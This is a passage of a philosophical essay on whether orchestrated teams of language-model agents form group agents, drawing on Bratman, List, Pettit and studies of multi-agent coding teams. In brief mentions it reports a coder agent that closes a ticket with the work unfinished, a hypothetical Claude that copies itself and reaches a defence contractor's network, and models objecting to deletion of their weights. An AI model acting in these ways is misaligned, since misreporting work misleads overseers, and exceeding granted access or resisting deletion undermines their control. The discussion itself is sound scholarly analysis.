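Each coder intends to close its own ticket, but it is less clear that either intends the team to deliver a working patch. In Shapiro's test case, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. When Charlie says halfway through that he is quitting, Baker doesn't mind, because he will be paid anyway. Baker intended to scrape but never intended that the two of them paint the house. The patch team looks similar, since its coders seldom claim the "follow-up" tickets that would finish the job.

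Real teams give more mixed evidence. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) includes messages from an idle agent that repeatedly offered to take over a teammate's pending tasks. Bratman's theory predicts this kind of help from someone who intends the joint result. But language models are trained to be helpful to everyone, and 45% of the replies in that run achieved nothing.

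The patch team fails the condition of interlocking intentions because the reviewer's intention does not depend on the coders having theirs. The reviewer's job is to judge the code, and it would approve the same patch if a human or a simple script had written it.

The members' plans fit together because the lead model wrote separate tickets and the software holds back any ticket whose prerequisites are unfinished. But Bratman requires the participants themselves to intend the fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, two painters whose plans matched by accident, and who would do nothing to resolve the conflict if one chose green and the other purple, would not be cooperating in the right way.

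Language-model agents have done badly when they had to fit their work together themselves. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of its shared coding tasks, around 50% lower than one agent that built both features alone. The agents broke explicit promises, misjudged their partners' plans and overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly. Some pairs coordinated spontaneously, which often led to success. The models tested are now more than a year old.

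**Interdependent persistence.** Neither coder's goal depends on the other's. A coder whose ticket depends on unfinished work has to wait, but it keeps its goal. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs, a blocked agent announced in 13 consecutive rounds that it was standing by.

**Openness.** Every member can read the ticket board, so each can learn who is doing what, but not much about why, since the coders never see the clinics' letter and the reviewers never see the coders' notes. Even full access might not be enough. La Malfa and colleagues report that language models tend to merge everything they have read, without separating what they know from what another agent knows.

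The lead model and the routing code make most of Bratman's conditions unnecessary because they fit the members' plans together, which human partners would have to intend and negotiate.

### When one party supplies the plan

Shapiro thinks that Baker and Charlie still paint the house together intentionally, although neither intends that they do so. He therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. Someone must have designed the plan, at least partly, so that the members could carry out the joint activity. Each member must accept the plan, which includes letting the others do their parts, and must carry out their own. They must settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge. Authority helps because a person in charge can make the members' plans fit together by giving orders.

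The patch team comes much closer to meeting these conditions, so its members may well act together in Shapiro's sense. But in his example only Abel intends for the house to be painted, and the lead model has the same role in the patch team. It wrote the tickets so that together they would produce a patch. Since the lead model is itself a member, a defender of the members-only view can say that the "team's goal" is really the lead model's goal.

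Carlini's compiler team had no lead model, and Carlini wrote the tests, which puts Abel outside the team. In such a case, the members-only view has to agree with the instrument view about whose goal the finished product serves, and the two differ only over whether the members' smaller goals, such as fixing a particular bug, are their own.

Bratman's theory also cannot rule out group agents. He shows that people can act together without a group mind, which removes only one reason to believe in group minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student cares only about a career and a mortgage, but the country can still have the aim of winning. In the same way, the coders' indifference to the clinics does not prevent the team from having a goal that they lack.

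### Teams as distributed systems

Computer scientists can describe these teams as distributed systems, without mentioning team goals. A distributed system is a set of computers that work on one job by exchanging messages. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that language-model teams share four properties with such systems. The members are independent, because each has only its own context and a partial view of the whole. They also work concurrently, coordinate through communication, and are fallible.

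The comparison yields predictions. By Amdahl's law, a job shared among *s* processors can run at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast as on one processor, where *p* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. With five processors, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work can run in parallel and about 1.2 when 20% can.

The researchers tested this on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. In the first experiment, an ordinary sorting program assigned the tasks in advance. Teams gained most on highly parallel work and almost nothing on highly serial work, as the law predicts.

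In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and they did worse.

| Median result | Program assigned the tasks | Agents chose their tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest member | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same files at once, replaced each other's finished work and attempted tasks before the earlier steps were ready. They lost less time to slow teammates, though, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. A few lines of sorting code coordinated these agents better than they coordinated themselves, which supports the idea that a team's apparent unity often comes from its orchestration, at least for small teams of these models.

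The evidence is weaker against the group-agent view. Mieczkowski and colleagues offer the comparison as a guide to design, and open with the software engineer Frederick Brooks's remark that adding people to a late project makes it later. Dividing work also slows human organisations, which are the standard candidates for group agency. A firm can be described in terms of delays and conflicts whether or not it has goals.

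La Malfa and colleagues add that language-model teams lack much of what the older field of multi-agent systems required. In that field, agents run asynchronously, each acting on its own schedule and coping with what the others do. They found only 22 works on language-model teams that explicitly dealt with asynchrony, in a literature of more than 1,400 papers. They also found that, of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that the parts do not have alone, only a few defined a clear way to measure it. They argue that without a measure, real coordination is hard to tell from coincidence.

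La Malfa and colleagues also describe the opposing opinion, common among companies that sell these tools, that an orchestrator can manage agents as components that need no social abilities. This would undermine the members-only view as well, because a component that only carries out its assigned step is a poor candidate for an agent. The researchers want developers to train models to cooperate and compete with each other. Members trained this way might come to meet Bratman's conditions.

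### Counting copies of one model

Lewis and Bratman could assume that a group has a definite number of members. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) shows why this assumption fails for AI. In its story, set in 2030, a user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The lawyers ask whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. The same question arises if the patch team's lead, four coders and three reviewers all run on a single model.

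One view is that each instance is an agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a version of this view in which the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which chips run it. They call this individual a virtual instance. Chips are poor candidates for the individual because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres.

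The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the model connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses the internal results it computed for earlier text. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicts the 101st token (a word or piece of a word), these results give it 64,000 links to the previous 100 tokens.

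This answer suits the members-only view best. The patch team has eight members with separate information, and they can disagree. But the members exist only briefly. A coder's context ends with its work, whereas the "follow-up" habit lasts for months. Carlini's loop started a new session whenever one ended, so his 16 agents were really 16 places filled by a long series of instances. What a coder did can explain each ticket, but the habit depends on what successive coders have in common, which is the model's training and the orchestration, and neither is a member.

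Another answer is that the agent is a role, such as the security reviewer, which survives a restart. But the company's engineers wrote the role into a prompt, so such an agent consists partly of the orchestration, which supports the instrument view. Models can also lose their roles. La Malfa and colleagues describe how the two models in Camel, a system in which they prompt each other, sometimes swapped roles by accident.

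Beckmann and Butlin consider personas, which are deeper than assigned roles. A persona is a stable profile of dispositions that researchers can trace to particular directions in a model's internal activity. For example, training a model on insecure code can give it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. On one of their proposals, all the conversations in which a model has the same persona belong to the same mind. The three reviewers could then be a single agent if they share a persona, even though their instructions differ. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such views as preliminary.

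The last possibility is that the agent is the underlying model. The patch team would then contain only one agent, so it could not meet Bratman's conditions, which require more than one. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers rejects this answer because a model is an abstract mathematical function, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts.

Copies also fail to coordinate as one agent would. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs, three copies of Gemini claimed the same task in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Their shared training led them to choose the same task but did not give them a shared plan. The same model may also be working for other companies at the same time, so if the model were the agent, it would extend far beyond the team. Neither the team nor its members would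 then be the agent, and the members-only view would be false.

Asking the models does not settle the matter, because what a model will defend depends on a self-conception that people can change. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models with different conceptions of what they are. Models that thought of themselves as an agent with tools objected to the deletion of their weights (the numbers set by training) in 19–70% of responses, and four of the five models tested did so less often than when they identified with their weights.

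Arbel and colleagues propose counting AI agents by their goals, so that each stable unit with its own coherent set of goals is one agent. Their reason is that a legal penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. They suggest a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, which would hold money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly organised companies would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues predict that the surviving companies would behave as coherent agents, even if some of the AIs working in them did not share their goals. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if having coherent goals makes something an agent, a whole team could be an agent, just as a member could.

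## The view that the team is an agent in its own right

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be an agent in addition to its members. They had firms, courts and states in mind, but their definition of an agent does not require a group's members to be human.

Under their minimal definition, an agent has representational states (its beliefs), motivational states (its goals) and the capacity to act on both. List gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. No single member of a group has to have the group's beliefs or goals. The group's procedures determine those beliefs and goals and direct members to act on them.

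Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) uses the example of a robot to show how little the definition requires. The robot's only goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. When a bottle falls over, the robot registers its size, shape and position, rolls towards it and lifts it. The robot may misjudge objects in bad lighting or knock a glass to the floor, but it is reliable in normal conditions. A sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent in Pettit's view, because it copes with too narrow a range of changes.

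On this account, the robot can be an agent even though engineers built it and chose its goal. Pettit expects agents to pursue their goals because of some history of selection or design. Evidence that designers supplied a team's purposes, the main support for the instrument view, therefore does not refute the group-agent view.

### Why List thinks group agents are real

List claims that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" can be literally true, though many people would accept it as shorthand for what its managers intend. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents. If our best explanations of something's behaviour require a property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property, which is the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in electromagnetic fields.

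List's evidence comes from economics and political science. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. Scholars of international relations often modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Such a group can be an agent even if its members disagree, as long as observers still need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

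The argument excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public good are not group agents either, even if they share intentions. So a team of AI agents could meet all of Bratman's conditions for acting together without being a group agent.

List distinguishes his view from Daniel Dennett's, which holds that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. List takes such predictive success as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, but he thinks meeting them is what makes it an agent. The difference matters for orchestrated teams such as Carlini's compiler agents, which looked determined because a loop kept starting new sessions. Dennett could accept the loop as one way of making a system predictable as an agent,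 whereas List would want to know which states of the whole system are its goals.

It is not clear that explaining AI teams requires treating them as agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues used Amdahl's law to predict how a team's speed would change with its number of members, without mentioning goals. Their work does not address what a team will do when its usual route is blocked, which is where goals normally help with prediction. Suppose an engineer who knew only that the patch team aims to close tickets could predict how it would behave with a redesigned ticket board and different models as coders. If studying each member's prompt gave worse predictions, List's argument would apply to the patch team much as it applies to firms.

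### Organisation, and a rescue on a beach

Peter French's work on corporations describes the kind of organisation that might do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, French's early work treated firms as "full-fledged" moral persons because of their internal decision structures. These structures combine organisational rules, which set out levels of authority, with policy and procedure rules, which allow people to recognise a decision as the corporation's own, taken for corporate reasons. When a manager signs a supply contract with the board's approval and under the purchasing policy, the company has bought something, but it has not acted when the same manager signs the lease on a holiday flat.

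The patch team has both sorts of rules. The lead model assigns work and the reviewers judge it, and a patch counts as released only when the tests pass and two reviewers approve. If a coder copied its changes straight onto the clinics' system, the coder would have acted, but the team would not have released a patch. Any well-run business software has similar permissions and approvals, though, so French's rules can't make a system an agent unless it also has reasons of its own.

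Pettit's test for telling a real group agent from an apparent one adds a condition that ordinary approval software does not meet: something about the group must determine what it would do in other circumstances. In his example, people on a beach see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to save the child, because nobody can manage the rescue alone. If there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and found the child in danger at a cliff edge, nothing about the group determines what it would have done. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would hit upon.

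A company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, which Pettit describes as a plan for making plans. There is a fact about how it would revise its beliefs and intentions if things were different, at least within the range of situations it is organised to handle, and this fact remains true when its staff change. Pettit calls this capacity purposive flexibility.

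The patch team has some of this flexibility. If the fault lay in the database instead of the time calculation, the lead model would write different tickets, and if a coder crashed, the routing code could start another. But real teams have also relied on people outside them for flexibility. When Carlini's 16 agents all got stuck on the same bug, Carlini found a way to divide the work. OpenAI's researchers, not the agents, decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and move agents over from the other prize problems. In both projects, people supplied part of the plan for making plans. Pettit does not require an agent to cope with everything, so these teams might still count as agents over the narrower range of situations in which they adjusted without help.

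### Three reviewers and one release

List and Pettit must also show that a group's beliefs and goals are more than a summary of those of its members. Their main argument rests on the discursive dilemma, a generalisation of a paradox that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges.

Suppose the company changes its review process. Instead of covering security, speed and tests separately, each of the three reviewers now answers the same three questions about a patch:

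- *p*: the patch works
- *q*: the patch is safe
- *r*: the team should release the patch

All of them accept the company's policy that the team should release a patch if and only if it works and is safe, so *r* is true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true. They vote as follows.

| | *p* (works) | *q* (safe) | *r* (release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
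| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each reviewer is consistent. B thinks the patch is unsafe and C thinks it doesn't work, so both would hold it back. Yet most reviewers think the patch works, most think it is safe, and most think the team should not release it. Together, these verdicts contradict the policy all the reviewers accept, so a team that adopted all three could not act on them coherently.

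The company's engineers can avoid the contradiction by letting the reviewers vote only on release. Two of the three vote no, so the team does not release the patch. Alternatively, the reviewers can vote only on the premises, *p* and *q*, and the routing code can draw the conclusion. A majority accepts each premise, so the team releases the patch, although two of its three reviewers think it should not.

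Under the premise rule, we cannot tell what the team will do just from how each reviewer would vote on release. Suppose C had agreed with B that the patch works but is unsafe. A would still favour release, and B and C would still oppose it. But only A would think the patch is safe, so the majority would reject *q* and the team would hold the patch back instead of releasing it.

A team can reach a decision that every member opposes. If the reviewers also vote on a third premise, that the patch runs fast enough, and each rejects a different one of the three, every premise passes by two votes to one. The code then releases a patch that all three reviewers would have held back.

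In 2002 List and Pettit published a theorem, since extended by other researchers, showing that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Roughly any procedure is liable to produce contradictions if it settles the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone. Letting one reviewer make every decision would avoid the contradiction, but the team's view would then just be that reviewer's view.

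List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken together, but not question by question. In their terms, the group's attitudes supervene on the members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless the members' contributions do. They say that a group that meets the demands of consistency has to develop "a mind of its own". Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes, and that such groups are bound to resolve it by imposing reason on the collective.

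How often the contradiction would arise in an AI team depends on how much the reviewers disagree. If each of the three reviewers decided *p* and *q* by tossing coins, there would be 64 equally likely patterns of votes. The contradiction requires one reviewer who accepts both premises, one who accepts only *p* and one who accepts only *q*. Six of the 64 patterns fit, so it would occur about 9% of the time. Reviewers that always agreed would never produce it. Copies of one model that read the same code may come close to always agreeing, in which case the team's verdicts would match its members'.

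The process also has to collect views on connected questions. The patch team's original rule only counts approvals, so the team takes no position on whether the patch works or is safe, and has none to contradict.

Spiegel thinks that even a real dilemma does not reveal a group mind. In her view, List and Pettit could simply say that the attempt to form a group view has failed. In practice, the members go along with some output, knowingly or not. She also points out that List and Pettit describe their own case for the autonomy of groups as epistemological, because it rests on the difficulty of deriving a group's attitudes from its members'.

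This last point has more force against the patch team than against a government. The premise rule is a few lines of code, and anyone who has the votes can work out the verdict by hand. The derivation would be much harder for a team like OpenAI's, whose agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. But if autonomy depended only on difficulty, better analysis tools might remove it. The dilemma shows that nobody can infer the team's view on each question from the members' views on that question. It leaves open whether something can be an agent if its members and a rule fully determine it. List and Pettit accept that groups are fully determined in this way and think that they can still be agents.

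Pettit's own solution to the dilemma requires more of the group than the premise rule does. In his straw-vote procedure, members vote on each question in turn and check each result against earlier ones. When a result is inconsistent with those, they identify the votes that conflict and discuss which to give up. A, B and C could decide that the patch doesn't work after all, that it isn't safe, or that the team should release it. The votes do not determine which option they choose, so Pettit describes the group's voice as something the members construct.

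Engineers could build this into the patch team by having the routing code send inconsistent votes back to the reviewers for discussion. The code would enforce consistency, but the reviewers would choose how to achieve it. The team would have more influence over the outcome, and the engineers less, than if the verdict were calculated by the premise rule.

### Looking for the conditions in the patch team

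The simplest way to apply List and Pettit's account to the patch team is to treat its ticket board as its beliefs, its task and reward as its goals, and its tools as its means of action.

| Condition | Candidate in the patch team | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Representational states | The ticket board | Partly: it steers the work, but little keeps it accurate |
| Motivational states | The clinics' task and the company's score | Poorly: they can conflict, and the score lies outside the team's work |
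| Capacity to act on both | Tools that edit files, run tests and release patches | Well, within limits that the engineers set |

What the board represents changes what the team does, because the software unlocks dependent tickets when a member marks a ticket as complete. The board can also be wrong, as any representation can. When the coder with the queued reminders closed its ticket without repairing the difficult cases, the board represented an unfinished job as finished, and the team carried on as though it were.

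But Pettit requires an agent to form its beliefs reliably, and the board changes only when a member changes it. A ticket closed by mistake stays closed unless a member checks it against the actual state of the reminders. Much of what the members find out never reaches the board. The coder had noted which cases it skipped, but the reviewers never saw its notes.

Goals are the weakest part of the mapping. When a repair is difficult, the clinics' task and the company's score conflict, because the clinics want every reminder fixed and the score rewards a closed ticket. The score also acts from outside the team, shaping later jobs without any member consulting it when deciding what to do. Similarly, a breeder can select horses for speed over many generations without any horse wanting to be fast.

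A better candidate for the team's goal would be whatever disposition its prompts and training have produced, such as a tendency to get tickets closed. To be a goal and not just a habit, this disposition would have to show purposive flexibility. The team would be more like Pettit's robot if it found different ways to close tickets as circumstances changed, and would resemble the sunflower if the coders always split awkward repairs the same way, whether or not that helped.

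The team meets the condition on action most easily. It changes the company's software and thereby the messages that patients receive. It needs a person's permission to edit patient records, but a bank can still act even though it needs a regulator's permission to do many things.

Pettit's account of human groups also requires members to go along intentionally, though not necessarily willingly, with what the group asks of them. A worker who signs up to avoid starvation can still be a member, as long as the worker at least foresees contributing to what the group does. Pettit contrasts human groups with ant colonies and beehives, which he counts as group agents of a kind even though their members act more or less mechanically.

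The patch team might qualify as an agent under either description. If its coders understand from their prompts that their tickets contribute to a larger job, they go along in roughly the way Pettit requires, even without having seen the clinics' letter. If it is a mistake to say that the coders understand anything, the team could still be an agent in the way that a hive is.

A human group also needs a voice that establishes what it thinks and wants. In Thomas Hobbes's simplest arrangement, the members agree to follow the word of a single spokesperson. The patch team's lead model does this job when it interprets the request and hands out tickets. But Pettit warns that a group under one spokesperson may really be an individual agent with helpers, and the members-only view describes the lead model in the same way. The case for a group agent is therefore stronger when several members contribute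 to a decision through a procedure, such as the reviewers' straw votes, than when one model directs the rest.

Finally, Pettit observes that a group with a voice of its own can commit itself. Someone who merely reports an attitude can later say that they misread their own mind. A group cannot use this excuse for what its authorised voice states, because those statements determine the group's attitudes. The group can also pledge an intention, which rules out the excuse that it changed its mind, and other people can sue it if it breaks its word.

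The patch team might write in its release note that all reminders will arrive on time, but the clinics would hold the software company to that promise, just as the tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had said. The team has no money or reputation of its own to stake on its word. Pettit allows that, strictly speaking, a group agent might form without the capacity to make commitments. But that capacity is a large part of what makes firms and states convincing examples of group agents, and the patch team lacks it.

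### From social to electronic hardware

List extended the theory to AI in 2021. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that something is an agent because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. List applies this to three kinds of "hardware": biological in animals, electronic in robots and software, and social in firms and states. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. Like a computer system, a firm combines information from several sources and has to keep its beliefs up to date and consistent.

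List compared firms with single AI systems, and remarked that researchers on multi-agent systems had paid more attention to how agents interact than to whether the system as a whole becomes an agent. An orchestrated team combines the two cases. It has the structure of a group, with members whose views may conflict, but its members and the rules that connect them are software. If hardware makes no difference to agency, the lack of human members doesn't prevent the team from being a group agent.

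The members make up the team, while the designers only cause it to exist, and this difference weakened Velasquez's argument. The discursive dilemma is needed to show that the team's attitudes do not simply repeat its members'. List argues that no comparable result is needed to separate an AI system from its makers, because its attitudes do not supervene on theirs. Defenders of the group-agent view can therefore answer both rival views, though List also allows that AI systems with limited capacities and little autonomy may be best seen as advanced tools.

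### Who wrote the rule

A rule turned the reviewers' three conflicting sets of opinions into one consistent decision, and an engineer wrote the rule. Had the engineer preferred a vote on whether to release the patch, the team would have held it back. One objection is that the team's "mind" on the question is really the engineer's opinion about how to combine reviews, applied by software. On this view, the dilemma shows only that somebody has to impose unity on a group, and in an orchestrated team a designer does so.

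Defenders of group agency can reply that human institutions also inherit their rules, so if rules written by someone else ruled out agency, few old institutions would be agents. A judge may join a court whose voting procedure was set before she was born, and most employees never see the document that founded their company. Pettit requires founders and latecomers alike to go along with the group's procedures. List includes founders and institutional designers among the people who can share responsibility for what a group does, but he does not treat the group's actions as theirs.

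Pettit holds that people form a group agent by undertaking to reason as a collective. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how a collection of people could do this unless it were already an agent. The patch team avoids this difficulty because engineers set up its collective reasoning before any member started work. But this also means that the team never undertook to reason collectively, so if group agency must originate as Pettit describes, the team is not a group agent.

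The team is less like a court or company after its founding. Judges can argue about what a rule means, press for a change or resign. Pettit notes that the members of a human group agent ultimately remain in charge of it. The engineers who control the patch team are not members of it, and they can replace the premise rule at any time without giving the reviewers a say.

Subsidiary companies are in a similar position. A parent company can dismiss a subsidiary's directors and rewrite its constitution, but people still say that the subsidiary decides things in the meantime. However, the directors usually have some discretion over how they reach decisions, and a fixed rule in the routing code gives the reviewers no such discretion. The reply therefore answers the objection that someone else wrote the rule, but not the worry about continuing control. It also leaves open whether inherited goals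 can ever be a system's own.

Some possible group agents would have no single designer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. Drawing on List and Pettit, it suggests that human-level AI agents could form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, which might have representational and motivational states distinct from those of their members. People could orchestrate such groups deliberately, or the groups could emerge from markets in AI services. If agents work more efficiently when they specialise, they will need to coordinate, and the report predicts that group agency may easily follow.

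The objection about the engineer's rule would not apply to a group that formed through a market. But coordinating through a market does not by itself make a group an agent. Prices can direct work to the agents that do it most cheaply without the market as a whole having any goal, and List's villagers cooperated without being a group agent. To form a group agent, some of the AI agents would also have to set up a lasting way of forming joint beliefs and goals, as the founders of a company do.

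A deliberately orchestrated group could be far more centralised than any human firm. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could talk, fairly literally, to every employee, with little need for layers of management, and they add that the members could be copies of a single model. Such a group might act with great unity, but it would be close to Hobbes's single spokesperson, so its unity alone would not show that it was a group agent rather than one very well-connected individual. Genewein and colleagues also say that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because it comes from giving different prompts to the same general model, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open how far a collective of similar language models can achieve more than its members' abilities would suggest.

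## The view that agency comes by degrees as outside support is replaced from within

The orchestration layer does much to hold a team together. Defenders of the instrument view treat it as a sign of whose purposes the team serves, and defenders of group agency reply that courts and companies also run on rules that someone else wrote. On the fourth view, a team that relies on its designers for everything that keeps it together and on course is hardly an agent, and it becomes more of one as it takes over these functions.

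The idea draws on evolutionary biology. The distant ancestors of every animal were single cells that lived alone. Some began to live in groups, and the groups eventually reproduced as wholes, as animals do now. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Similar transitions occurred when genes joined into chromosomes and when microbes merged into complex cells.

### How an environment can make groups evolve

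Natural selection requires variation, differences in reproductive success, and offspring that resemble their parents. Single cells meet all three requirements, but a loose clump of cells does not, because it has no way to produce another clump. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that selection among clumps cannot explain how clumps first came to reproduce, because it requires clumps that already reproduce.

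Rainey's solution is that the surroundings can supply what the clumps lack. In his example, bacteria in a pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can grow there only if they cling to a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and perishes, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. So mats vary, new mats resemble the ones they came from, and long-lived mats leave more successors, although no bacterium has evolved to form a group. Rainey's example illustrates ecological scaffolding, in which an outside structure makes a group behave as a unit of selection before it can do so unaided.

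In 2020 Rainey, Black and the philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat built a mathematical model of the process, which Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, summarises. It runs in a cycle:

1. A single cell founds each of many separate food patches, which hold limited food.
2. The cell and its descendants divide. Mutations make some of them divide faster and others slower.
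3. No cell can leave its food patch. Once the food runs out, the cells there die.
4. After a fixed time, long enough for many cell generations, some cells disperse, and each founds a new food patch. The more living cells a food patch has at that moment, the more new ones it founds.

Wherever fast-growing and slow-growing cells share a food patch, the fast growers take over. But a patch full of fast growers runs out of food early and has few living cells left when dispersal comes. Slow growth spreads through the whole population if dispersal comes late enough, but fast growth wins if it comes while food is still plentiful. The timing of dispersal, which no cell controls, decides which kind of group succeeds. Late dispersal can even favour cells that leave no descendants, like the body cells of an animal.

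These groups would disappear quickly without their scaffold. If cells could move between food patches at any time, fast growers would invade one patch after another. Bourrat therefore distinguishes three reasons why a group might seem to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. An observer may just be counting it as a group, as with a herd of deer that is fast only because each deer is fast. An outside structure may be responsible, as with the mats on the reeds. Or the group may have internal mechanisms that keep it going when its surroundings change, as an animal does. Only the last kind is a full individual in his sense, and the wider the range of disturbances a group can withstand, the more of an individual it is.

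### What remains when the scaffold goes

Endogenization is the process by which a group comes to maintain for itself what an outside scaffold first supplied. To show that it is possible, Bourrat simulated 200 food patches in which a cell's growth rate also affected how it moved. Fast-growing cells tended to leave their patch, while slow-growing cells tended to stay and made it harder to invade, as if they used resources to make a glue. At regular intervals, groups whose cells grew slowly enough could send out one cell to found a new group.

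Without a scaffold, the average growth rate rose from 1 to nearly the maximum of 2. When a scaffold blocked all other movement between food patches, the rate fell below 0.3 under most conditions. Bourrat removed the scaffold after 1,500 cell generations and ran the simulation to 30,000. If groups were small and could reproduce often, the rate stayed below 0.5, because a slightly faster mutant tended to exhaust its food before its descendants could spread. With larger groups or longer intervals, fast growth returned. Bourrat calls the analysis preliminary.

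In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) worked out more exactly when a trait outlasts its scaffold. In their model, each patch holds *R* units of food. A cell that eats a unit either divides or leaves for an unoccupied patch. When the food is gone, the remaining cells die and the supply renews.

In a simple version, each cell divides with a fixed probability *θ* and otherwise leaves, whatever its neighbours do. Each value of *R* has one best value of *θ*. When the researchers change *R*, *θ* moves to the new best value, and when they change *R* back, *θ* returns, so the scaffold has no lasting effect.

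In another version, cells can sense whether they have company. A lone cell divides with probability *θ*, and a cell with company divides with probability 1 − *θ*. At *θ* = 0.5, company makes no difference. At *θ* = 1, a lone cell always divides and a cell with company always leaves, so every two units of food produce one departing cell. A patch with 100 units of food then produces 50 departing cells, the most it can.

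When *R* is 100, *θ* can evolve to either of two stable values: about 0.41, where cells coordinate slightly worse than if they ignored each other, or 1. Groups with values in between send out fewer cells, with the fewest near 0.66, so a population that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.41 and stays there. When *R* is 20, this barrier disappears and *θ* rises to 1. The researchers therefore lowered *R* to 20 temporarily, then restored it to 100. If the population had passed the barrier by then, it stayed coordinated. If not, it fell back to 0.41. Periods of intermediate length could lead to either result, because mutations arise at random.

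Doulcier and colleagues derive three conditions for endogenization:

- Without the scaffold, both the old trait and the new one are stable.
- With the scaffold, the old trait is unstable.
- The scaffold lasts until the population has passed the barrier between them.

This effect is called hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. Two populations in identical surroundings, with *R* at 100, could behave differently because one had once spent time with *R* at 20.

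In this model, a trait persisted only if it concerned how cells responded to each other, though other models might allow other traits to persist. The effect tends to disappear in large groups. At any moment, the coordinated groups contained only one or two cells, or about four in a variant with looser assumptions.

### The orchestration as a scaffold

The routing code in an AI team resembles the gaps between the reeds, because it determines which members interact. Shared memory lets later jobs inherit the results of earlier ones. Engineers impose selection from outside when they keep the versions of a team that score better.

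The closest biological parallel is an experiment that Rainey describes. Researchers grew two strains of one bacterium together in 60 small wells. The strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept only the 30 communities closest to yellow and started two new communities from each. After 35 rounds, yellow communities persisted. When the researchers instead chose communities at random, as a control, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

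Similarly, the engineers in the patch example keep the versions of the prompts that do best on closed tickets. Like yellowness, the score belongs to the group rather than to any member, and people chose it as the basis for selection. Rainey expects that further selection for yellow would favour bacteria that interact in ways that keep the mixture stable, until the communities no longer needed the researchers' sorting. This has happened in a theoretical model of such communities, but it did not happen in the experiment.

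On the degrees view, one can ask of each kind of support how much of it the team already provides for itself.

| Support | Who provides it in the patch team | What the team would do if it took this over |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Engineers list the members in a file | Replace a deleted reviewer |
| Division of work | The lead model writes tickets, and software enforces their order | Wait for unfinished steps without being blocked |
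| Memory | Members write on a board that engineers designed | Check the board against the facts and reorganise it |
| Standard of success | Engineers write the tests and the score | Set its own tests and keep them under pressure |

The lead model belongs to the team, so the team already provides part of its own division of work, but it provides almost none of its standard of success. Evidence from real teams suggests that even that division depends heavily on outside support, since the agents tested by Mieczkowski and colleagues did worse when they had to divide the tasks themselves.

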